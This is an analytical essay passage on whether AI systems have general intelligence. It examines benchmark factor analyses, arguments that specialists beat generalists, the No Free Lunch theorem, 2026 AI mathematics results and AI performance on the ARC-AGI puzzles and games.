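Researchers have since applied the same statistics to AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in place of mental tests. One factor usually explains most of the variance in scores. Krakauer cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which it explained about 66% across 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for 96 versions of recent models. Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks gave 90%.

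These percentages mean that the benchmarks rank the models in much the same order. They are higher than the percentages for people, but that does not make the models more general than people, for the same reason that a higher percentage would not make the chess programs general.

Benchmarks agree partly because the samples mix old and new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that benchmarks correlate more strongly when the sample covers several years, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell from 90% to 77%. After a similar adjustment by Zhu, the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true fall could be zero. One factor still dominated in both analyses. Krakauer also reports that it weakened to 64% after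 reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but that figure rests on four models, too few to establish a trend.

Model size may explain some of the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews an earlier analysis in which the factor labelled "comprehension" correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The number of factors depends on the method and the tests. The earlier analysis found three, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) extracted eight.

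Scores on individual test problems correlate with each other much less than scores on whole benchmarks do. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the main component explained 50.5% of the variance within a benchmark of software repairs and only 16.5% within a benchmark of programming tasks. The weaker correlation between problems is partly expected, because a benchmark's total score averages out the luck and quirks of single problems.

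To test how much one number leaves out, Zhu also hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, a simple average of the others predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors raised this to 81%. The gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data worse. A single number therefore accounts for most of how current models rank, though probably not all of it.

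It is less clear why performance on different tasks correlates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once. Newer phones similarly have better cameras, faster chips and brighter screens, so these qualities correlate, even though a better camera does nothing for the screen.

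Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Relative to their overall level, these models were good at operating computers and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched what Anthropic was thought to be working on. But the component was only borderline significant, and developers could invest in separate skills even in a world where skills carry over well.

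The difference matters for adaptability because only in the deep world should we expect a model that improves on familiar tasks to also improve on ones its developers never considered. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something truly unusual, but acknowledges that such tasks are hard to identify because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training.

### Generality without intelligence

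Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose evaluating generality instead of intelligence. They argue that scores on different tasks can correlate because the tasks make overlapping demands, so the correlation doesn't require a single underlying capacity. They define a system's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, weighted by each task's probability. They base this definition on multitask learning, in which a system trains on many tasks and reuses what they have in common.

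In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares a robot for only handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that serves all three sports. The third optimises for all three and gets a flexible robot, but this engineer knew polo would be tested. A fourth sport that the engineers didn't know about would be a fairer test of the robots' generality, and would also test whether they can adapt.

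Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating overall performance by a factor of about √*n*. A hundred tasks would give an estimate ten times as precise as one task. This is the usual rule for random samples, and it holds if the testers draw the tasks at random from the whole range they care about. However, the final formula in the proof wrongly implies that the error would vanish with enough questions on a single task, when even a million games of chess would not show how well Deep Blue performs other tasks.

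They also adopt the 2021 measure of generality but change the formula for spread. With their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 8 has a spread of 6.5, while the specialist that solves one domain in four has a spread of 4.6. Because a smaller spread means greater generality, the specialist counts as more general. The original formula avoids this result.

The main proposal still holds despite these mistakes, since performance across many tasks is worth measuring whether or not a single capacity explains it. But somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. A hospital can choose tasks from its own work, but there is no such natural list for testing a claim about general intelligence.

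### Ranking without a scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem has no solution. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by success at many goals in many environments, but they see no non-arbitrary way to list all the goals and environments and weigh them against each other. One formula could give a system a score of 3.56, but another, equally plausible formula would give a very different one. For example, seeing and grasping take complex processing, and nothing determines how much they should count relative to verbal puzzles.

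Counting only what people are good at would also be biased. People cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electric fields in water, and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that mixes superhuman abilities with failures few people would make. One absurd mistake would not show that such a system lacks general intelligence.

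The choice of weights can decide who comes first. Suppose Ann scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for vision, and Ben scores 5 and 6. With equal weights Ann leads by 6 to 5.5, but if vision counts twice as much, Ben leads by about 5.7 to 5. Cal, who scores 4 and 2, comes last with any weights, because Ann and Ben both beat Cal at both tasks. Stretching either scale would still leave Cal last, as long as higher scores stayed higher.

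So a rough ordering can hold without an exact scale, much like the partial ordering Yudkowsky settled for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept some such comparisons, since they grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. Their argument rules out a single precise score, but not every judgement that one system is more generally intelligent than another.

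Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes a similar point about tests. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. The research group METR rates AI models by how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. The figure was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to these minutes, Lewis notes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The order of the two models is believable, but the size of the gap between them depends on the scale.

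Even a rough ranking works best among similar systems. Lewis argues that one axis fits people fairly well because their brains are alike, and another fits language models because they are also alike, but that the two axes match poorly. A model's rank among other models is therefore a poor guide to which human tasks it can do.

A machine could surpass people in nearly everything even if there were no common axis on which to compare them. As in the comparison of Ann with Cal, the machine would only have to do better at almost every task, however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built so differently from brains. Their doubt is about what machines will be able to do, so only results on particular tasks can settle it.

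## Whether people are general, and whether specialists must win

Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "complete BS" on a podcast (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argues the point at length in the paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues, which proposes measuring progress by speed of adaptation.

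The case for specialised machines rests on three claims: people are specialised, no finite mind could be general, and a specialist beats a generalist that has the same resources. If all three are true, it is a mistake to expect one machine to surpass people in nearly everything, and developers would do better to build separate machines for tasks such as predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

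### Magnus Carlsen and human blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues reject as circular two reasons why people might count as general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a trip, climbing stairs and following an abstract argument. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. In both cases, they object, the standard of generality is drawn from tasks humans do. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers, which is known as Moravec's paradox.

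Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. LeCun put it this way on the podcast: "Chess. We suck." He explained that people lack the speed and memory to search through many lines of play.

This is true, but it concerns level of skill rather than breadth or adaptability. Carlsen's brain did not evolve for chess, and slow search and limited memory restrict how well he plays, but he still learned the game. A better example would be a game that machines or animals can play and people cannot learn at all.

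Goldfeder and colleagues come closer to that with echolocation, which bats do much better than people. They think people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They are partly right, because people write the tests of general ability and can include only tasks they have thought of. But we know about many of our blind spots, such as our inability to see ultraviolet light or picture a four-dimensional object, and we have built instruments and mathematics to make up for them. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though far less precisely than a bat. There may be other blind spots that nobody has noticed, but we cannot tell how many there are or how much they matter.

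### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. A general one, as Hassabis uses the word, has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains approximate Turing machines, and compared the large models behind today's AI to Turing machines too. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

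Hassabis also drew a different conclusion from the chess example. Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move, so of course he does not play perfectly. Hassabis was impressed that people invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would not matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

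They are right that the Turing machine comparison proves little. Part of Deep Blue ran on a general-purpose supercomputer, which could also have run a checkers program if somebody had written one. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can likewise carry out any calculation by following instructions, without understanding it. The ability to run any program is common, and it did not enable Deep Blue to come up with a new program when the task changed.

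The invention of chess is better evidence, because nobody had given people a program for inventing it. Physics is stronger evidence still, since people may have invented a game that suits them, with a board small enough to take in at a glance. Nobody designed atoms to suit human minds, and atoms behave in ways that contradict everyday intuition, yet people worked out the rules. This took many people a long time, with the help of writing and instruments, so some of the credit belongs to societies rather than to single brains.

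Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Generality comes in degrees, and this ability makes people much more general than Deep Blue. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues think the word matters because researchers who take people as the model of generality may aim only to imitate human abilities.

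### The No Free Lunch theorem

The claim that no finite mind could be general relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. The theorem is about searching. An algorithm looks for a good point in a finite set *X* by checking points one at a time, never the same one twice. At each point *x* it learns a value *f*(*x*) from a finite set *Y*. Then for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any number of checks *m*:

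Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂), summed over all functions *f* from *X* to *Y*

Here *d* is a sequence of *m* values that the algorithm might find. If every possible function counts equally, all algorithms are equally likely to find any given sequence, so they perform equally well on average.

Suppose each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find at least one coin. Whichever box she opens first is empty in four of the eight arrangements, and whichever she opens next is also empty in two of those four. She therefore fails in two of the eight arrangements, whatever her strategy.

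Wolpert had published a similar result for learning in 1996. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen.

Goldfeder and colleagues infer that intelligence defined to cover everything computable is an impossible goal. They also restate the theorem in terms of energy, saying that an approach that uses limited energy on a finite set of tasks will do better than one that spreads it over infinitely many. That point about limited energy is sensible, but it differs from the theorem, which would hold even for algorithms with unlimited energy and computation.

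The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. A specialist has the same average performance as any other system, because whatever it gains on some functions it loses on others. In a world where every function was equally likely, Deep Blue would do no better than a program that searched at random. Learning would be useless too, since opening one box would reveal nothing about the others. The theorem would then rule out both general systems and the adaptable ones that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build.

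Schumacher, Vose and Whitley identified the strict condition under which the theorem applies in 2001. If all the functions in a set count equally, the theorem holds exactly when shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. Suppose the three boxes always contain two coins in neighbouring boxes, either the left and middle or the middle and right. Shuffling could put the coins at the two ends, which never happens, so the theorem does not apply. A searcher who opens the middle box first always finds a coin on the first try, while one who starts on the left fails half the time.

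The real world is more like the boxes with neighbouring coins, because warm places are usually near other warm places and most objects keep their shape from one moment to the next. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a learner succeeds by making assumptions that fit its problems. But the assumptions can be very broad. A learner that assumed only the regularities of the physical world would be specialised compared with a universal intelligence, yet it could learn almost anything people might ask of it.

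For the same reason, the theorem does not count against Legg and Hutter's definition. Their formula gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones, while the theorem requires equal weights. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. That is correct, but the formula only ranks agents by overall performance, so an agent can rank high while failing in most environments.

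### Counting functions

Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument based only on counting. They write that there are so many possible functions that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them. For example, a task might have *n* yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no answer, such as deciding whether a picture made of *n* black or white squares belongs to some category. There are 2^*n* possible pictures, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible functions.

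| Inputs (*n*) | Possible pictures (2^*n*) | Possible functions (2^(2^*n*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 50 | About 1.13 × 10^15 | 2^(1.13 × 10^15) |

Giving each yes-or-no function of *n* binary inputs its own label takes 2^*n* bits. Suppose a brain can store 10^15 bits, a generous figure that allows ten bits for each of about 10^14 connections between brain cells. Labels for functions of 49 inputs need about 5.6 × 10^14 bits, which fits, but adding one more input doubles that and exceeds the brain's capacity. A chessboard has 64 squares, so there are ways of sorting patterns on a chessboard that no human brain could represent.

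More memory barely helps, because doubling it makes room for only one more input. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could handle 265 inputs, too few for a picture of 17 by 17 squares.

So the claim that no finite mind could represent every function is true, but nearly all of these functions are patternless, meaning that no description of one is much shorter than a list of all its answers. This also follows from counting. If the full list has *N* bits, there are fewer than 2^(*N* − 10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one function in 1,024 can have one. A person can know a patternless function's answer for a picture only by being told it, so nobody, however intelligent, could learn the function from examples.

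Tasks that people care about can be described without listing the answer for every possible input. The short question "Does the picture contain a vertical line?" specifies the right answer for an enormous number of pictures. Recognising a face or diagnosing an illness takes a much longer description, but still a tiny one compared with a list of every possible image or patient. Real tasks are not an even sample of all possible functions, because a fairly small number of physical laws and processes produces most of what we see.

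A mind could not store every function with a pattern at once either, but it has to learn only the ones it encounters. A function with a description a million bits long would take up a billionth of a memory of 10^15 bits. Similarly, a person can be able to learn any human language without having room in memory for all of them.

A function can have a short description and still be impossible to learn. A good encryption program may be only a few hundred lines long, yet nobody can predict its output from examples without the key. People therefore cannot learn everything that has a pattern, and machines may be able to learn some things that people cannot. The counting argument applies equally to people and machines with the same amount of memory, so finding out what those things are requires testing.

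### Why a specialist might win anyway

Even if general minds are possible, specialised ones might be better. Goldfeder and colleagues point to evolution, where a species that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any of them. They expect the same of AI because of negative transfer, in which training a network on two tasks can make it worse at each. A network of limited size has to share its parameters among all its tasks, and two tasks may push the same parameter in opposite directions during training.

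They think it highly unlikely that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either task. Their example of success is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein, which was a dramatic advance on earlier methods. Its designers chose both the training data and the network's structure for that one task.

Those who argue that specialists must win allow an exception for a generalist that becomes specialised internally. Some large models already send each input to only part of their parameters, so that different parts can specialise. This exception weakens the argument considerably, because a user who asks one system to do two jobs does not care whether the same parameters do both.

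The condition of "equal resources" also matters. Suppose two laboratories have 100 units of computation each. One uses all of it to train on proteins, while the other uses 50 units for proteins and 50 for laundry. If practice with laundry doesn't help with proteins, the specialist has twice as much useful training on proteins. If the two tasks are instead algebra and geometry, and half of the practice carries over, the generalist has the equivalent of 75 units for each. The specialist is still ahead in its own subject, unless it runs out of new examples to learn from.

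But the budgets are rarely equal. A general model has many kinds of customers, who might together pay for 2,000 units. Split evenly over ten tasks, that is 200 units each, twice the specialist's whole budget. So even if nothing carries over between tasks, the general model can outperform a specialist with a more efficient design.

### Focus and hand-built knowledge

The evidence is easy to misread because it often mixes two kinds of specialisation. Designers can restrict a system to one domain, or they can build their own knowledge of a domain into it. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that methods that make good use of growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and expect that people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that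 the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

All four combinations exist:

| | Mostly hand-built knowledge | Mostly learned |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | Deep Blue | AlphaZero's chess player |
| Many domains | Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people have entered since 1984 | Language models |

AlphaZero's win over the hand-built version of Stockfish was evidence for Sutton's lesson but not for generality, because both programs played only chess. A test of whether focus helps has to compare a system that concentrates on one domain with one that does not.

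### Programming contests and the mathematical olympiad

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) makes a comparison of this kind. OpenAI gave o1, a general-purpose model that reasons at length before it answers, further training on programming, and engineers designed a procedure for contests. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and used hand-written rules to choose which to submit.

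This specialisation worked. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates players much as chess federations do, o1 was rated 1673. The extra training raised its rating to 1807, and the full contest procedure raised it to 2214. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi did about as well as the median contestant when it had the usual 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have won a gold medal.

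The next general model, o3, did not use the hand-written rules. It reached a rating of 2724 on Codeforces, and on the same olympiad problems it scored above the gold threshold with only 50 submissions per problem. It had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a simple, slow program and comparing its answers with those of its faster solution.

Specialising had therefore added 541 points to o1's rating, but o3, the next general model, was another 510 points ahead. The first gain fits the claim that a specialist beats a generalist with the same resources, since OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1. The comparison with o3 is better evidence about hand-built knowledge than about focus, because o3 had practised programming too, along with much else.

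In 2024, Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step against fixed rules. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them. Together with a separate program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

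A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. The problems were different from the previous year's, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Google DeepMind had also trained its model on theorem proving and given it good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. This is still a kind of specialisation, but the same model can also write a letter or a computer program.

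### The mathematics of 2026

Research problems, unlike olympiad problems, have not already been solved, and in 2025 AI contributions to research were still modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results with some months of work. It was more remarkable that one system obtained them across several areas of mathematics.

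In 2026, general-purpose models began to settle famous mathematical problems. OpenAI's publicly released language model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than fifty years (Scientific American, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by GPT-6 Astra in six fields, including high-dimensional geometry and cryptography.

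In September, an unreleased OpenAI model went further and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven with a million-dollar prize. In October, OpenAI published hundreds more results from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

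Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. This puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified it as correct.

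Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing, programming and office work. An unreleased research version had already made a major improvement on decades-old work on the same problem, as Axios reported in September. Anthropic says that result was an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) describes one step in this work, on a night in early August. One copy of Claude, running in the programming tool Claude Code, gave another copy an idea to work on. The second copy spent three and a half hours on it without success, but then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested and got a new result.

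Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis together. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with the decisive step, a way to imitate for whole numbers a trick that had worked in a simpler version of the problem. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician.

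Marcus may be right about this proof, though the October results show that less famous problems often need no such guidance. But his point is about whether AI can replace mathematicians. In comparing specialists with generalists, it matters more that Alpöge chose a general model when he could have used any of Anthropic's technology. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that computer scientists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in their field.

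Breadth seems to have been useful in itself. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof of the full hypothesis also draws on ingredients from across number theory. A system that knew only one branch of the subject would have been less likely to find such connections.

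But all of this breadth is within mathematics. Nothing suggests that knowing about law or cooking helped with the zeta function, and AI companies have invested heavily in mathematical ability. One could therefore see these models as mathematics specialists that happen to share a network with many other specialists, much as Goldfeder and colleagues allow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding, which would limit what the proofs show about adaptability. The claim that specialists must win would still be wrong, because the general models won in a domain that had its own specialised systems.

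### Chess

Direct tests suggest that specialists are still far ahead in chess. In August 2025, the data science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Carlsen, who commented on the games, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200, typical of a casual player. His own rating peaked at 2882, and the best chess programs are several hundred points stronger than that. Newer language models may play much better than o3 did, but the gap is very large.

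The chess program Stockfish can beat any person while running on an ordinary laptop, whereas a large language model needs far more powerful hardware to write a single paragraph. Stockfish wins because nearly every operation it performs has to do with chess, not because it uses more computation.

The kind of network behind language models can play chess well. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained such a network only on chess, using ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the positions. Without searching ahead, it reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. It had 270 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Specializing in one domain clearly helped here, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict.

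Chess suits a specialist unusually well because the rules never change, a computer can play millions of practice games, and knowledge of anything else is almost no help. Mathematical research suits a specialist less well, because a proof may need an idea from a distant field and no simple rule generates unlimited good practice problems. Most jobs resemble research more than chess in these respects. Protein folding is closer to chess, because it has one fixed kind of question and many known answers to learn from.

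### Using specialists as tools

A general system can win at chess without being good at chess itself. A language model that can operate a computer can play at Stockfish's level by downloading Stockfish, giving it the position and copying the move it recommends. Likewise, a general system that needs the shape of a protein can run AlphaFold.

The mathematical results already depended on tools. The copy of Claude that worked through the night in August made 53 tool calls in 54 messages. The Riemann proof would be of little use without Lean, since nobody could check 17 million lines by hand. Lean is about as specialised as a program can be, because its core only checks whether each step follows from the rules. In another project, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took them eleven days. The only mathematics people contributed was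 the one-line statement of the theorem.

A general system can also build a specialised tool when none exists. If somebody invented a new board game, a language model might play it badly, but it could write a program that implements the rules and then train a player by AlphaZero's published method. People have long done the same. Deep Blue's designers built a machine that beat Kasparov at chess, though they could not beat him themselves.

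Relying on specialist tools has limits. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and clever programming could not have replaced that data. A tool also needs a clear task, and running a school is too loosely defined for a tool like Stockfish. The general system has to recognise that it needs help, choose the right tool and notice when the answer makes no sense. People can use the same tools, so a machine that wins at chess by consulting Stockfish has no advantage, except perhaps speed, over a person who also consults it.

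Within those limits, tools greatly weaken the argument about proteins and laundry. A system that combines a general model with specialised programs can be the best at both, even though a single network may well be unable to. Building those programs does not make the general model any worse at its own work.

### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that specialised systems might make a generalist unnecessary. He expected AI to develop into many services, each doing a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One service would develop new ones. Together they could do everything that people expect of a superintelligent machine, though no single system would have all the abilities or pursue goals of its own across all of them.

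Drexler's reasons were partly about safety, since people can test a service with a narrow job more easily than a machine that might do anything. He also thought the industry already worked this way, with engineers building each system for a specific purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly recommend using the strongest available specialists and, where necessary, combining them into larger systems that engineers deliberately coordinate.

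Many jobs do not divide neatly into separate tasks, which is one difficulty for Drexler's picture. Somebody who runs a company has to weigh a legal problem against a hiring decision and a late delivery, and separate services would each have only part of the information. Developers have also found it cheaper to train one large model for translation, summaries and programming than to train a model for each. In these respects, AI has followed Drexler's picture less closely than he expected.

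In other respects it has come closer. When one copy of Claude assigned work to another, the second copy acted as a service in Drexler's sense, with a defined job and a few hours to do it. But both were copies of the same general model, which could have done an unrelated job the next day.

Drexler's proposal also relies on adaptability more than it first appears to. When no existing service can handle a task, the service that develops new ones has to work out what the task requires, where to find suitable data and how to recognise success. In 2019, human engineers did this. A machine that replaced them would have to cope with each new unfamiliar task, even if everything it built was as narrow as Deep Blue.

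## How well current AI adapts to unfamiliar tasks

Researchers need to find a task that is unfamiliar to a machine before they can test how well it adapts. That was easy with Deep Blue, which was built only to play chess, but it is much harder with a language model, because its training data may include something similar.

The best-known attempt to measure how well AI adapts to unfamiliar tasks is Chollet's ARC-AGI series, which began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now develops the tests and runs yearly contests.

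### Puzzles and games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid. For instance, the rule might be to turn the largest of several blue shapes red.

Memorising old puzzles should not help, because every puzzle has its own rule and gives too few examples for a program that learns from statistics alone. Knowledge of the world should not help either, because the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside or outside one another. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

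ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that take more steps to work out. People need about five minutes for an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the puzzles with simple computer games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to press something, watch what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and then make a plan. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

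The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar signs, such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The foundation published 25 of the 135 games and keeps the other 110 private.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Suppose a person finishes a level in 10 actions. An AI that takes 20 is half as efficient, and the foundation squares this ratio, so the AI scores 25% for the level. With 100 actions it would score 1%. Later levels carry more weight than early ones. An AI may think for as long as it likes between actions without lowering its score. Like Chollet's formula, the score therefore rewards learning from little experience but ignores how much computation the AI uses.

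Most people would score below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 people, with ten trying each game. It kept a game if at least two of the ten finished every level. The human standard for each level is the result of a middling player among those who finished it, so people who gave up do not lower it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

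### From 20% to 100%

In the first contest, in 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying out combinations of operations that people had written by hand. Language models became much larger over the next few years but still did badly. In 2024, contest entries reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a program keeps adjusting its network's parameters while it works on the test. Scores then rose rapidly with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's table of results.

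The contests allow only systems that run offline on limited hardware, so their scores rose later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

AI scores fell almost to zero on the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best model at its release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as a person, but finishing a level just before that point still earns about 4% for the level, so a score of 0.5% means the model finished few levels beyond the easy opening ones. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models sometimes mistook a new game for one they already knew.

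Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (on the easier public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

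GPT-6 Astra played games it had no instructions for and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down how each game worked as a set of logical rules, and made up its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This is adaptation in the ordinary sense of the word, because the model worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game and used them, with less trial and error than most people need.

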